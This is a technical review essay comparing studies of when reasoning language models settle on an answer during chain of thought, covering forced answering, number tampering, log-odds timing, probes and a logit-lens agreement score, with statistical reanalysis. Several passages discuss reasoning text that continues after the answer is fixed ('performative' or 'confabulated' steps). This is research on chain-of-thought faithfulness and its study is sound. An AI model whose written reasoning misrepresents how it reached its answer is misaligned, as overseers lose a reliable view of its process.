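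Even a clear gain from filler doesn't prove that the model worked on the question during the filler. When Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions in Qwen3-235B from reading anything before them, the gain on multiplication without worked examples remained. The filler can't have held partial results in that case, so it must have helped in some other way, perhaps by changing how the model distributed its attention. For a closed model, researchers see only the higher score, which fits either explanation.

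## The point of commitment in three reasoning-model families

Withholding a whole chain of thought shows whether a model needs it, but not how much of it. To measure that, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut chains short after every sentence and recorded the answer each time. They tested OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and Google's gemma-4-26B-A4B, all reasoning models. In all three, the final answer usually arrives within a single sentence of the chain, and later text rarely changes it. That sentence comes much earlier in some models than in others.

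The questions came from four benchmarks: MATH-500 (competition mathematics), AIME 2025 (harder competition mathematics), ZebraLogic (logic puzzles with many linked clues) and GPQA-Diamond.

### Cutting the chain after every sentence

The method is forced answering, with one cut before the first sentence and one after every sentence. The model always writes its most probable next token, and a program checks whether the forced answer is equivalent to the full chain's answer, so that 3/2 and 1.5 count as the same. A chain of n sentences yields n + 1 forced answers, each with a step confidence pᵢ, where i is the number of sentences kept. The commitment boundary i* is the sentence that produces the largest single rise in confidence:

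Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁, and i* = the i with the largest Δᵢ

The researchers also sort the cuts into stages, using a threshold halfway between the confidence with no chain and the confidence after all of it:

τ = p₀ + ½(pₙ − p₀)

The stage is "no guess" if pᵢ is at or below τ. If pᵢ is above τ, the stage is a "mid-guess" when the forced answer differs from the final answer and a "final guess" when they match.

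Scalena and colleagues define pᵢ in two ways. In the main text it is the probability of the most likely next token, and in an appendix it is the probability of the first token of the final answer. These definitions can give different values, as in the invented six-sentence chain below, where the final answer is 72 but the model favours 18 after the second sentence.

| Sentences kept | Forced answer | Probability of top token | Probability of "72" | Stage |
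|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | No guess |
| 1 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.06 | No guess |
| 2 | 18 | 0.80 | 0.08 | Mid-guess |
| 3 | 18 | 0.70 | 0.12 | Mid-guess |
| 4 | 72 | 0.93 | 0.93 | Final guess |
| 5 | 72 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Final guess |
| 6 | 72 | 0.96 | 0.96 | Final guess |

The probability of "72" rises most at sentence 4, from 0.12 to 0.93, so the boundary falls there. The top token's probability rises most at sentence 2, where the model adopts a wrong answer. The researchers presumably used the appendix definition, because they report that a chain cut at the boundary gave the full chain's answer in every case they checked. But the mid-guess stage only makes sense with the top token's probability, since a model that favours 18 gives 72 a low probability.

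Reading only the first token can also make different answers indistinguishable. On one AIME question, Qwen3-14B's final answer was 49, but it had earlier guessed 420 and 406, which also start with the token "4". A high probability for "4" could therefore mean any of the three. The researchers discard chains with such collisions, which make up about 9 per cent of chains on average but 57 per cent for Gemma on AIME, where it often writes out a calculation as its answer. That would leave about 39 of Gemma's 90 chains, so its result on this benchmark is based on very little data.

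### Which checks covered all three models

Finding a boundary in every chain doesn't show that the answer arrives suddenly, because any rising sequence has a largest step. If confidence rose by equal amounts at every sentence, with a little noise, the method would still pick out one sentence as the boundary. Most of the evidence that the jump is sharp comes from gpt-oss.

| Check | Models and tasks | Finding |
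|---|---|---|
| Position of the boundary | All three, four benchmarks | Usually well before the end of the chain |
| Words such as "wait" and "but" at the start of sentences | All three, three benchmarks | About as common after the boundary as before |
| Clustering of confidence | gpt-oss, MATH-500 | Mostly near p₀ or near pₙ, with little in between |
| Size of the largest jump | gpt-oss, MATH-500 | Median 4.6 times the second-largest |
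| Wrong guesses in repeated attempts | gpt-oss, MATH-500 | Separate chains for one question share most of them |
| Altered numbers | gpt-oss, AIME 2025 | More damaging before the boundary than after |

Scalena and colleagues show average curves for Gemma and Qwen that rise steeply at the boundary. But they lined up the chains at their largest jump, so the average would rise there even if most chains had climbed fairly steadily. The curves also show that Gemma and Qwen often favour wrong answers with high confidence long before the boundary, while gpt-oss does so mainly just before it.

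The researchers altered numbers in the chain to test whether the text on either side of the boundary matters. In the first condition, they kept the chain only up to the boundary and changed a share of its numbers by up to 5 in either direction. In the second, they kept the whole chain and changed numbers only after the boundary. When they changed 20 per cent of the numbers, gpt-oss still gave its original answer in 61 per cent of runs in the first condition and 95 per cent in the second. When they changed half, the figures were 27 and 72 per cent.

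The researchers call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it has little or no effect on the answer, but a 28 per cent rate of changed answers is high for such text. The two conditions are also unequal, because the shortened chain often ends just as the model states its result. A changed number there can replace the answer itself, with no later sentence to correct it, while the full chain keeps the original statement of the result.

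### Tampering can change what it measures

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), a group at Brown University, argue in *Schrödinger's CoT* that experiments of this kind can alter the process they are meant to observe. They also used gpt-oss-20b, giving it sums of two three-digit numbers and putting its reasoning into a fixed format, for example "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541, 541 + 5 = 546". They then changed one number, such as the second 511 to 611, and checked whether the next result changed to match, here from 541 to 641. Across five kinds of step, the result changed to match 39 per cent of the time on average, but only 21.1 per cent of the time in the step with the second 511.

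To test whether the model mostly ignores its written steps, Kang and colleagues repeated the experiment but forced the model to use attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens each position draws on, from other sums that they had not tampered with. The model now followed the altered number 73.3 per cent of the time. It did so only 14.7 per cent of the time with attention patterns from tampered sums, so freezing attention does not by itself produce the increase. They conclude that the model shifts its attention away from a number that doesn't fit. A step could therefore matter in an ordinary chain and stop mattering once someone alters it.

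A simpler experiment in the appendix supports this. The number 511 appears twice, and changing only the first copy altered the result 9.4 per cent of the time, while changing both altered it every time. The model seems to use the written number when the copies agree and to rely on other sources when they conflict. Similarly, changing only the last statement of the sum in the chain never altered the final answer, but changing the last two together altered it 99.2 per cent of the time.

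This affects how to interpret the test with altered numbers, which used the same model. The model may disregard a number changed after the boundary because it usually conflicts with an intact one before it. The 95 per cent figure could then reflect repetition in the chain as much as any lack of influence from the later text. This could also explain the drop to 72 per cent, since changing half the numbers is more likely to alter several copies of the same result.

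The objection is also limited, because borrowing attention patterns from other sums is itself an intervention. The researchers think it damages some of the model's mechanisms, so 73.3 per cent may not be the natural rate. They tested for this side effect only on gpt-oss. They repeated the basic experiment on a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 8 billion parameters, which followed altered numbers significantly more often, though its reasoning also had a different format.

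Scalena and colleagues partly address concerns like this one. Their main method only shortens the chain, so it introduces no conflicting numbers. They chose it partly because results from altered text depend on how the model interprets the alteration. However, they acknowledge that the cue for a final answer pushes the model to commit when it might have kept working. The boundary therefore marks where the model would settle on an answer if stopped there.

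### Why Gemma commits earlier than gpt-oss

Gemma often reaches its final answer after 13 to 23 per cent of its tokens, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss after 43 to 68 per cent. The ranges don't overlap, so Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty.

One reason for caution is that the position is a fraction of the chain's length, so it depends on how much a model writes after reaching its answer. Suppose that two models both reach their answer after 300 tokens. If the first then checks it for 1,000 more tokens and the second stops after another 200, the first commits at 23 per cent of the chain and the second at 60 per cent. A gap like the one between Gemma and gpt-oss could come entirely from a habit of rechecking that one developer's training encouraged.

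The choice of chains also affects the result. Scalena and colleagues dropped all chains where the model answered correctly without reasoning, or where reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. This makes sense for studying how reasoning changes an answer, but it removes the questions on which commitment comes earliest. Each model's average also covers a different set of questions as a result.

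Suppose that model X answers 60 of 100 questions correctly at once and settles on an answer halfway through the chain on the other 40. Model Y answers 10 correctly at once and settles halfway through on the other 90. Over all 100 questions, X settles on average at 20 per cent of the chain and Y at 45 per cent. Once the filter removes the questions each model answered at once, both averages are 50 per cent. The filter can therefore hide a real difference between families, or exaggerate one if the remaining questions are harder for one model than for another.

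It may also explain why difficulty seems to matter less here than in *Reasoning Theater*. There, the contrast between easy and hard questions came largely from MMLU questions that DeepSeek-R1 could answer from the start. Scalena and colleagues would have excluded most of those questions, and none of their four benchmarks mainly tests recall.

### Timing the last change of answer

*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* also forces an answer after every sentence, but it times commitment by the last change of answer and ignores confidence. Its main results are for Qwen3-4B, whose answer changed at least once on 32 per cent of queries. The rate was about 80 per cent on mathematics questions and about 2 per cent on questions about which software tool to use.

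The paper also includes tests of three larger Qwen3 models and of gpt-oss-20b at two reasoning-effort settings. The mathematics questions come from the same source as MATH-500, and the multiple-choice questions come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

| Model | Maths: answer never changes | Maths: tokens after last change | Multiple choice: answer never changes | Multiple choice: tokens after last change |
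|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | 42.6% | 58.6% | 35.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.8% | 45.8% | 50.5% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 18.2% | 50.5% | 55.4% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 31.2% | 50.5% | 67.9% | 40.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | 8.0% | 25.4% | 50.3% | 35.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high effort | 9.9% | 39.5% | 56.1% | 47.0% |

The token shares seem to cover only questions where the answer changed, because counting the rest as 100 per cent would put the figure for Qwen3-4B on multiple choice above 58.6 per cent. This paper therefore also leaves the earliest commitments out of its timing, but reports how common they are.

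On mathematics, gpt-oss at medium effort again settles late, with only a quarter of its text coming after the last change, compared with half for Qwen3-14B. Raising the effort setting cuts this gap from 25 percentage points to 11. On multiple choice, the higher setting leaves gpt-oss with a larger share of text after the last change than any Qwen model. Scalena and colleagues ran gpt-oss at medium effort, so part of what they attribute to its family could come from the effort setting.

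Model size has no consistent effect. As the Qwen models grow, the share of text after the last change rises on mathematics but falls from 64.7 to 45.2 per cent when the task is to write a search query.

The position of the last change also depends on whether brief changes count. A forced answer often switches for a sentence or two and then switches back. This happened about 3.4 times per mathematics chain in Qwen3-4B. If a new answer counts only once it has held for several sentences, the share of text after the last change rises from 42.6 to 51.8 per cent in Qwen3-4B, and from 50.5 to 70.2 per cent in Qwen3-30B-A3B. The 20-point rise in Qwen3-30B-A3B is as large as the gap between the top of Gemma's range and the bottom of gpt-oss's.

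### Timing commitment by log-odds

Zhang and colleagues computed the model's preference between yes and no at each token, without cutting the chain. The lead is the number of tokens between the point where this preference becomes stable and the visible verdict. They mainly used Qwen3-4B, which had to fill in a five-line template. In the basic task, it wrote two partial sums, a total, the word "even" or "odd", and a verdict on whether the total was even.

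The lead averaged 17.4 tokens on this task, where the verdict came at token 43 on average. It averaged 19.7 tokens with a reworded prompt, 17.2 with "affirmative" and "negative" in place of yes and no, and 31.1 on a task that compared two sums. The lead was also positive in Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B, so this is one of the few commitment measures that researchers have repeated on models from different developers.

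The lead is measured by treating only the verdict line as revealing the answer, but a reader can already infer it from "even" or "odd" on the line above. In a rerun that controlled the output format more tightly, the lead on the basic task fell to 3.5 tokens, about the distance from that word to the verdict. Much of that lead may therefore come after the text has made the answer clear. On the comparison task, the lead in the rerun was still 13.7 tokens.

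An early strong preference also predicted the final answer poorly on the even-or-odd task. Zhang and colleagues tried stopping the model as soon as the preference was strong and had kept the same sign for three tokens. On the three versions of this task, the preference at that point matched the eventual answer only 51 to 52 per cent of the time, because it often reversed later. On the comparison task, it matched 95 per cent of the time.

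The three methods can identify different moments. On the invented chain, the largest jump and the last change both fall at sentence 4. If the model briefly returned to 18 at sentence 5, the last change would move to sentence 6 while the largest jump stayed at sentence 4. The log-odds could begin to favour the final answer before or after a forced answer matches it. Comparing the percentages and token counts from these studies would therefore require running all three methods on the same chains.

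### Moving a probe between tasks

Finding the boundary by cutting is slow, so Scalena and colleagues trained an attention probe for each model to recognise the three stages from hidden states at the ends of sentences. They trained the probes on MATH-500 and applied them unchanged to the other benchmarks. In the table, a late signal counts as a detection.

| Model and test questions | Detected | Too early | Exactly at the boundary | Median delay, share of chain | Tokens saved |
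|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 27% | 9% | 35% |
| gpt-oss-20b, other benchmarks | 69–97% | 3–20% | 20–23% | 3–23% | 6–35% |
| Gemma, MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemma, other benchmarks | 98–99% | 0% | 0–7% | 25–36% | 40–44% |
| Qwen3-14B, MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 4% | 19% | 48% |
| Qwen3-14B, other benchmarks | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% missed; 4–25% exact | 5–47% | 13–55% |

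The paper describes a detection as a signal within two sentences of the boundary. That is hard to reconcile with Qwen's results on MATH-500, where the probe detects 98 per cent of boundaries but the median delay is 19 per cent of the chain. The high detection rates more plausibly include any signal that comes after the boundary. The probes would then be good at recognising that an answer has settled but much worse at identifying when.

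Gemma's 62 per cent on the benchmark that supplied the training data is also odd. An appendix reports 95 per cent for the best Gemma probe on the same benchmark, so the figure in the table may come from a different version of the probe.

The probes transfer between tasks within each model, and stopping the chain at their signal works better than stopping every chain at a fixed fraction of its length. On MATH-500, the gpt-oss probe kept 98 per cent of the full chain's accuracy with 26 per cent fewer tokens. The comparison did not include a classifier that reads only the text. Models often state an answer in the text before they recheck it, so a probe may partly detect that statement.

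*Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* tested transfer less strictly, by training one linear probe on all four of its tasks and comparing it with a separate probe for each task. In Qwen3-4B, the shared probe did about as well as the specialised one on multiple choice. On mathematics, accuracy fell by 7.7 points when the shared probe saved about 860 tokens, and by 2.6 points when the specialised probe saved a similar number. The difference is about four questions, since the accuracy figures imply a test set of 78.

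How well a probe's success supports claims about commitment also depends on what the probe predicts. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) trained probes on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether the final answer would be correct. After only four tokens of reasoning, the average AUC was 0.84. But the questions were half easy and half hard, and Qwen solved 85.1 per cent of the easy ones and 32.1 per cent of the hard ones. A probe that could only tell easy questions from hard ones would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.77. Within each group the trained probe scored 0.77 and 0.72, so it detected more than the difference between easy and hard questions, but it could have done this without detecting an answer.

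David also found that the probe's accuracy appeared to decline later in the chain because the chains for easy questions had already ended. By token 512, only 566 of the 1,500 chains were left, and most were for hard questions. In any comparison by token count, such a change in the mix of questions can look like a change in the model.

### Moving a probe between prompts

Zhang and colleagues found that a direction can fail to transfer even when the model and the task stay the same. They trained linear readouts on Qwen3-4B's hidden states to predict how strongly the model prefers yes or no. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and actual values.

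| Tested on | Trained on the same prompt type | Trained on all three types | Trained on the other two types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.770 |
| Reworded prompt | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.444 |
| Different answer words | 0.929 | 0.936 | 0.728 |

A single readout can work on all three prompts if it is trained on all three. Otherwise, its accuracy falls sharply, especially on the reworded prompt. Adjusting for differences in the average and scale of the hidden states didn't help. The information is therefore present for each prompt but lies along partly different directions.

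Scalena and colleagues' probes may transfer better because their task is easier. They only have to detect that the model has settled on an answer, which could look similar across tasks, while a yes/no readout has to identify which answer the model prefers.

The direction that Zhang and colleagues found also has little effect on the output. The strongest push along it moved the preference by 0.115 on average, while the average shift needed to reverse the preference was about 2.6. It reversed the preference in 1.6 per cent of cases and never changed the answer the model went on to write.

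*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* supports the same conclusion by comparing three successive versions of Olmo-3-7B on addition. Probes could read the carried digits, but steering along the probes' directions did not change the carries correctly. Replacing hidden states with those from a sum with the opposite carry never produced the expected answer in 64 attempts. By contrast, the versions could use reasoning chains written by one another. They did about equally well when given the same chain, and chains from the last version helped all of them most.

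### Moving a probe between models

No study appears to have transferred a probe for a model's own answer or commitment, or a steering direction for its answer, from one model family to another. Researchers have transferred other directions, which shows how such a test could work.

To translate between the hidden states of models A and B, researchers run both on the same neutral text and fit a linear map in each direction:

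h_B ≈ M h_A + b, and h_A ≈ N h_B + c

A steering direction v in model A becomes Mv in model B. A probe goes the other way, because it has to score a state from B. Translating that state back into A's space and applying A's probe w gives

w · h_A ≈ w · (N h_B + c) = (Nᵀw) · h_B + constant

so the probe for B is Nᵀw. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Their directions were for the truthfulness of a statement and the sentiment of a review. Transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. Steering directions kept less of their effect in 11 of 12 comparisons, though nine of the 12 were inconclusive by the criteria that the researchers had set in advance.

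Steering directions transfer unevenly even within one model family. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) took directions that control the reply's language in Gemma 2 2B and transferred them to Gemma 2 9B, where they worked well for some languages and poorly for others. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes using small models to find directions for steering larger ones, on the assumption that different models represent the same concepts.

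The closest existing experiment, in *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026), changed one model's answer by inserting internal signals from another model through a linear map. These signals specify which question to answer. The two models, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H, were trained independently and have different architectures. The receiving model answered the other model's question in 90 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the format. The transferred signal specified what to look up in the receiving model's own prompt, so it did not need to contain an answer.

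An answer probe would be harder to transfer between models than a sentiment probe. Two models usually agree on whether a review is positive, but they can read the same question and settle on different answers, or on the same answer at different sentences. A fair test would give both models the same written chain, force an answer from each after every sentence, and score the translated probe against the receiving model's own answers. It would also need a baseline that uses only the text, because both models will represent an answer once they have read it in the chain.

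## Nine models on seven benchmarks: model, task and training

Scalena and colleagues concluded that a model's family affects when it commits to an answer more than task difficulty does. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, measured nine open models on seven benchmarks and found large differences between benchmarks but no significant difference between models. The two studies measured different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The published figures also show that models with similar averages can differ widely on a single task.

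### Belief-CoT Agreement

Li and colleagues split each chain of thought into steps and apply the logit lens at the end of every step. This gives p(t), the probability that the lens assigns to the correct answer after step t. A program separately checks whether the correct answer has appeared anywhere in the text so far. Belief-CoT Agreement (BCA) is the share of steps on which the two signals match:

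BCA = (number of steps where "p(t) > 0.3" and "the text contains the answer" are both true or both false) / (number of steps)

Suppose a chain has ten steps, the lens passes 0.3 at step 4, and the text gives the answer at step 8. The signals disagree on steps 4 to 7, so BCA is 0.6. If both happened at step 8, BCA would be 1.

The benchmarks include MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro. PrOntoQA tests logic with invented words, and ProsQA asks the model to find a path through linked statements. The last two are from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. One asks the model to deduce an order, and the other asks it to track objects that people swap. Models with R1 in their names are DeepSeek's distilled models.

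| Model | MATH | PrOntoQA | ProsQA | MMLU-Pro | Deduction | Tracking | GPQA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .738 | .914 | .280 | .904 | .669 | .807 | .779 | .727 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | .634 | .635 | .364 | .254 | .774 | .565 | .773 | .571 |
| Gemma 3 27B | .526 | .774 | .181 | .128 | .819 | .725 | .695 | .550 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | .579 | .807 | .307 | .895 | .871 | .804 | .808 | .724 |
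| R1 7B | .633 | .771 | .342 | .916 | .775 | .810 | .786 | .719 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | .581 | .496 | .236 | .193 | .704 | .508 | .789 | .501 |
| R1 14B | .600 | .495 | .365 | .245 | .486 | .896 | .812 | .557 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | .627 | .678 | .044 | .897 | .827 | .783 | .783 | .663 |
| R1 32B | .614 | .529 | .329 | .231 | .538 | .890 | .769 | .557 |

The mean of all 63 values is 0.619, so the lens and the text agree on about three steps in five.

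A model can have a high BCA without reporting its answer as soon as it has one, because a step also counts as agreement when neither the lens nor the text shows the correct answer. A model that never finds the answer can therefore score 1. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.779 on GPQA-Diamond, but it got none of 40 of these questions right at the first attempt in a separate test. Most of its agreement presumably comes from steps where neither the lens nor the text showed the correct answer.

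The text check can also mislead because it searches for the answer. On a multiple-choice question, it may succeed as soon as the model lists the right option, before the model has endorsed any. This might explain a result that Li and colleagues report on MMLU-Pro, where the answer appears in the text before the lens detects it. They interpret this as models retrieving the answer before they write their reasoning, but by their own definition the lens would then detect the answer first.

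### Checks on the lens

Li and colleagues compared the lens with Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into another prompt and has the model describe it in words. On 8,864 steps from three models, the two methods agreed about 75 per cent of the time. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes detected the answer and the lens did not. The researchers conclude that the lens is conservative, which seems right, and that BCA is therefore a lower bound, which doesn't follow. A missed answer makes BCA too low if the text has already given that answer, but too high if it has not, because the step then counts as agreement.

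A tuned lens agreed with the logit lens on at least 99.2 per cent of steps in four combinations of model and benchmark, none of which involved MMLU-Pro, where the models differ most. Moving the threshold anywhere between 0.1 and 0.5 changed the mean by less than 0.003, so the lens probability is nearly always below 0.1 or above 0.5. The mean in the threshold test was about 0.556, but the same eight models average 0.627 in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

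To test whether the model uses the signal, the researchers took the hidden state at the last token and subtracted its component along the direction that the output matrix associates with the answer token. They subtracted the component 1, 3, 5 or 10 times, where once erases it and more than once reverses it, and reported the multiple that changed the answer's probability most. They used 60 questions per benchmark for the 7B models and 20 for the 32B models.

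The largest effect was in R1 32B on ProsQA, where 55 per cent of answers (11 of 20) switched between right and wrong. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third to three quarters. On GPQA-Diamond the rate never exceeded 10 per cent. The paper reports no comparison with random directions, and at high strengths some outputs became repeated fragments of the answer word, so part of the effect may be general damage to the model. Removing the direction that produces a word could also stop the model from writing it even if the model had not yet committed to it. The experiment therefore gives only weak support for treating the lens signal as commitment.

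### Does the model matter?

Li and colleagues found no model effect in an analysis of variance on four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 3 27B and R1 32B (F = 0.91, p = 0.45). F compares the variation between the models' averages with the remaining variation, and a value near 1 is expected if the models do not differ.

A one-way test on the 28 values for these models reproduces the figure. This test ignores which benchmark each value came from, so it counts the large differences between benchmarks as unexplained variation. Because every model was run on the same seven benchmarks, a two-way test can remove those differences before comparing the models.

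| Source of variation, four models | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Between models | 0.150 | 3 |
| Between benchmarks | 0.858 | 6 |
| Left over | 0.461 | 18 |

The one-way test divides 0.150/3 by (0.858 + 0.461)/24, which gives 0.91. The two-way test divides it by 0.461/18, which gives 1.95 and a p-value of about 0.16. The two-way result is still not significant, but it is much weaker evidence that the models are alike.

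The paper also reports a Bayes factor of 32.9, meaning that the data are about 33 times as likely if the models don't differ as if they do. A standard approximation based on the Bayesian information criterion gives the same number from the same 28 values when it again ignores the benchmarks. Including the benchmarks lowers the factor to 2.9.

All nine models allow a fuller calculation. Each value in the table is the sum of four parts:

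BCA(model, benchmark) = overall mean + model effect + benchmark effect + remainder

Qwen2.5 14B averages 0.118 below the overall mean, and MMLU-Pro averages 0.101 below it. Adding both differences to the overall mean gives a prediction of 0.400 for this model on this benchmark. The actual value is 0.193, which leaves a remainder of −0.207. For Qwen2.5 7B, the prediction is 0.624 and the actual value is 0.895, a remainder of +0.271. Squaring the model effect, the benchmark effect and the remainder, and summing each over all 63 values, splits the variance into three parts.

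| Part | All seven benchmarks | Without MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 50.2% | 72.8% |
| Model | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| Combination of the two | 36.5% | 22.0% |

The effect of the particular combination of model and task is nearly three times as large as the model's average effect. It includes some random error, because there is only one value per combination, but probably not much. Even if BCA varied by 0.3 from question to question, an average over 130 questions would be off by only about 0.03, whereas the typical combination effect is 0.14. With all nine models, F for the model effect is 2.18, and p is just under 0.05. The Bayesian approximation still strongly favours no average difference, because it heavily penalises the eight extra parameters. It is therefore unclear whether the models differ on average, but they clearly differ on individual tasks.

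These differences can be large. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 scores 0.895 at 7B, 0.193 at 14B and 0.897 at 32B. The nine models fall into two groups, four between 0.895 and 0.916 and five between 0.128 and 0.254. Neither size nor family explains the split. Reasoning training leaves the 7B and 14B models in their groups but moves the 32B model from the high group to the low one. The gap between the groups looks more like a difference in how the models write their answers, or in how the text check scores them, than a gradual change in when they commit to an answer. GPQA-Diamond is also multiple-choice but shows no such split, so the answer format can't be the whole explanation.

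This one benchmark accounts for 65 per cent of the variation between models on the same benchmark. Without it, the F statistic for the model effect drops to 1.18 and the averages provide no evidence that the models differ.

The benchmark effect also comes mostly from one task. ProsQA contributes 64 per cent of the variation between benchmarks, though it has only 60 to 88 questions per model, and every model in the table scores 0.365 or less on it. Li and colleagues repeated the measurement on a tenth model, Gemma 3 12B, and describe the result as confirming the main pattern. Its average of 0.570 fits, but its highest score was 0.926 on ProsQA, where Gemma 3 27B scored 0.181. Even the ranking of tasks may therefore not generalise within a family.

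The nine models are also a poor test of differences between model families. Six descend from Qwen2.5, and the Llama, Gemma and Qwen3.5 lines have one model each, so the data can't separate a family's characteristics from those of a single model.

### Reasoning training at three sizes

The study's other purpose was to compare Qwen2.5 models with R1-distilled models of the same size and architecture. The table shows the distilled model's BCA minus the Qwen2.5 model's.

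| Benchmark | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | +.054 | +.019 | −.013 |
| PrOntoQA | −.036 | −.001 | −.149 |
| ProsQA | +.035 | +.129 | +.285 |
| MMLU-Pro | +.021 | +.052 | −.666 |
| Deduction | −.096 | −.218 | −.289 |
| Tracking | +.006 | +.388 | +.107 |
| GPQA-Diamond | −.022 | +.023 | −.014 |
| Mean | −.005 | +.056 | −.106 |
| Mean size of change, ignoring sign | .039 | .119 | .218 |

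The averages show no trend, and two of them depend heavily on a single benchmark. Without MMLU-Pro, the 32B average is −0.012, and without the tracking task, the 14B average is almost zero. However, the changes on individual benchmarks grow with model size, and some are consistent in direction. Agreement rises on ProsQA and falls on the deduction task at all three sizes, and both changes are larger in larger models. Reasoning training may therefore have real effects that differ between tasks and cancel out in the average.

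Li and colleagues also sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping kinds. The most common, at 58.0 per cent, is what they call a confabulated step, where the lens and text disagree and the lens probability changes by less than 0.02 from one step to the next. They interpret such steps as text written after the model has settled on its answer. But the criterion also covers the opposite situation, where the text already contains the answer and the lens stays flat near zero. They found a stable internal answer in every confabulated step they checked, but they checked only 1,704, under 2 per cent of the total. Another problem is that Gemma 3 27B limits extreme output scores through soft-capping, which compressed its probabilities so much that all 5,880 of its mismatches counted as confabulated.

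As a more direct test, the researchers cut chains at a confabulated step and had the model answer. The answers were correct 7.8 percentage points more often than after a cut at a random step, and 2.8 points more often than after a cut one or two steps away. The second comparison is fairer but still favours the confabulated steps, because the researchers cut at the confabulated step where the lens gave the correct answer its highest probability. The gain over nearby cuts appeared on four benchmarks but not on MATH-500, GPQA-Diamond or PrOntoQA. It was 5.6 points in models of 12 to 14 billion parameters and indistinguishable from zero in smaller and larger ones.

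The mix of mismatches changed more with training in larger models. Cramér's V, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones, was 0.058 at 7B, 0.155 at 14B and 0.289 at 32B. At 32B, the share of confabulated steps fell from 57.6 to 37.4 per cent, while the share of contradictory states, where the lens confidently disagrees with the text, rose from 7.1 to 28.9 per cent.

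The number of confabulated steps at 32B hardly changed, from 10,096 to 9,674 on the same questions. Contradictory states rose sixfold, from 1,246 to 7,480, which increased the total and so lowered the percentages for the other categories. Distillation therefore seems to have added contradictory states without removing many confabulated steps. Contradictory states almost always occur in the same chains as early convergence, where the lens settles on the answer at least two steps before the text gives it. The increase probably means that the distilled 32B model more often has the answer well before it writes it.

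The pairs are less closely matched than their names suggest. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the 7B distilled model comes from Qwen2.5-Math, but the comparison model is the instruction-tuned version of the general Qwen2.5 7B, so the two don't share an immediate base. The models in the 14B and 32B pairs do share one, but DeepSeek trained one model in each pair and Alibaba the other, so the differences could come from either developer's training. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the distilled models.

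Distillation and reinforcement learning can have different effects. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's preferred option before any reasoning with its final answer, on commonsense, law-school, puzzle and graduate-science questions. R1-distilled models changed their initial answer in 65 per cent of cases, instruction-tuned models in 25 per cent, and models trained directly with reinforcement learning (QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B) in 24 per cent. The distilled group included both Qwen and Llama models. When they changed their answer, the reinforcement-learning models corrected a mistake more often than the instruction-tuned models did.

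Lewis-Lim and colleagues suggest that distilled models rely on the chain of thought because they learned from another model's written procedures. They also found that these models start out much less certain. Another possibility is that the distilled models, trained only on long reasoning followed by an answer, are unusually bad at answering immediately. *Reasoning Theater* similarly found that probes predicted the small distilled models' answers better than forced answering did. Under either explanation, "reasoning training" is too broad a category for comparing models.

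### Why two studies disagree about family

In the commitment-boundary study, Gemma committed after 13 to 23 per cent of its tokens and gpt-oss after 43 to 68 per cent. BCA could miss such a difference completely, because it measures how well commitment coincides with the text, not where in the chain it happens. For example, if model X settles on an answer 20 per cent of the way through its chain and writes it at 40 per cent, while model Y settles at 60 per cent and writes it at 80 per cent, both disagree with their text for a fifth of the chain and so have a BCA of 0.8.

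| | Scalena and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Answer tracked | The model's own final answer | The correct answer |
| Readout | Forced answer | Logit lens |
| Threshold | Set for each chain from its own confidence | 0.3 for every chain |
| Steps | Sentences | Lines, sentences and words such as "therefore" |
| Questions | Only those where reasoning clearly helped | All |
| Chains | Several per question, sampled at random | One per question, always the most probable token |
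| Models | gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B, Gemma 4 26B | Nine others |

The filter on questions probably makes task difficulty look less important. Tracking the correct answer makes it look more important, because on hard tasks the score depends partly on how often the model is right.

The studies share two benchmarks, MATH-500 and GPQA-Diamond, which are the two on which the nine models differ least, with ranges of 0.526 to 0.738 and 0.695 to 0.812. The choice of tasks therefore can't explain why only one study found large differences between models on these benchmarks. The measure, the models or both must be responsible, and only running both measures on the same chains would show which. For now, the finding that family matters more than task is about the position of commitment in three models, while the finding that task matters more than model is about agreement with the text in nine others.

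### Putting models on a common scale

Before comparing models, researchers need to put at least four things on a common scale: position in the chain, depth in the network, the tokens that make up an answer, and accuracy.

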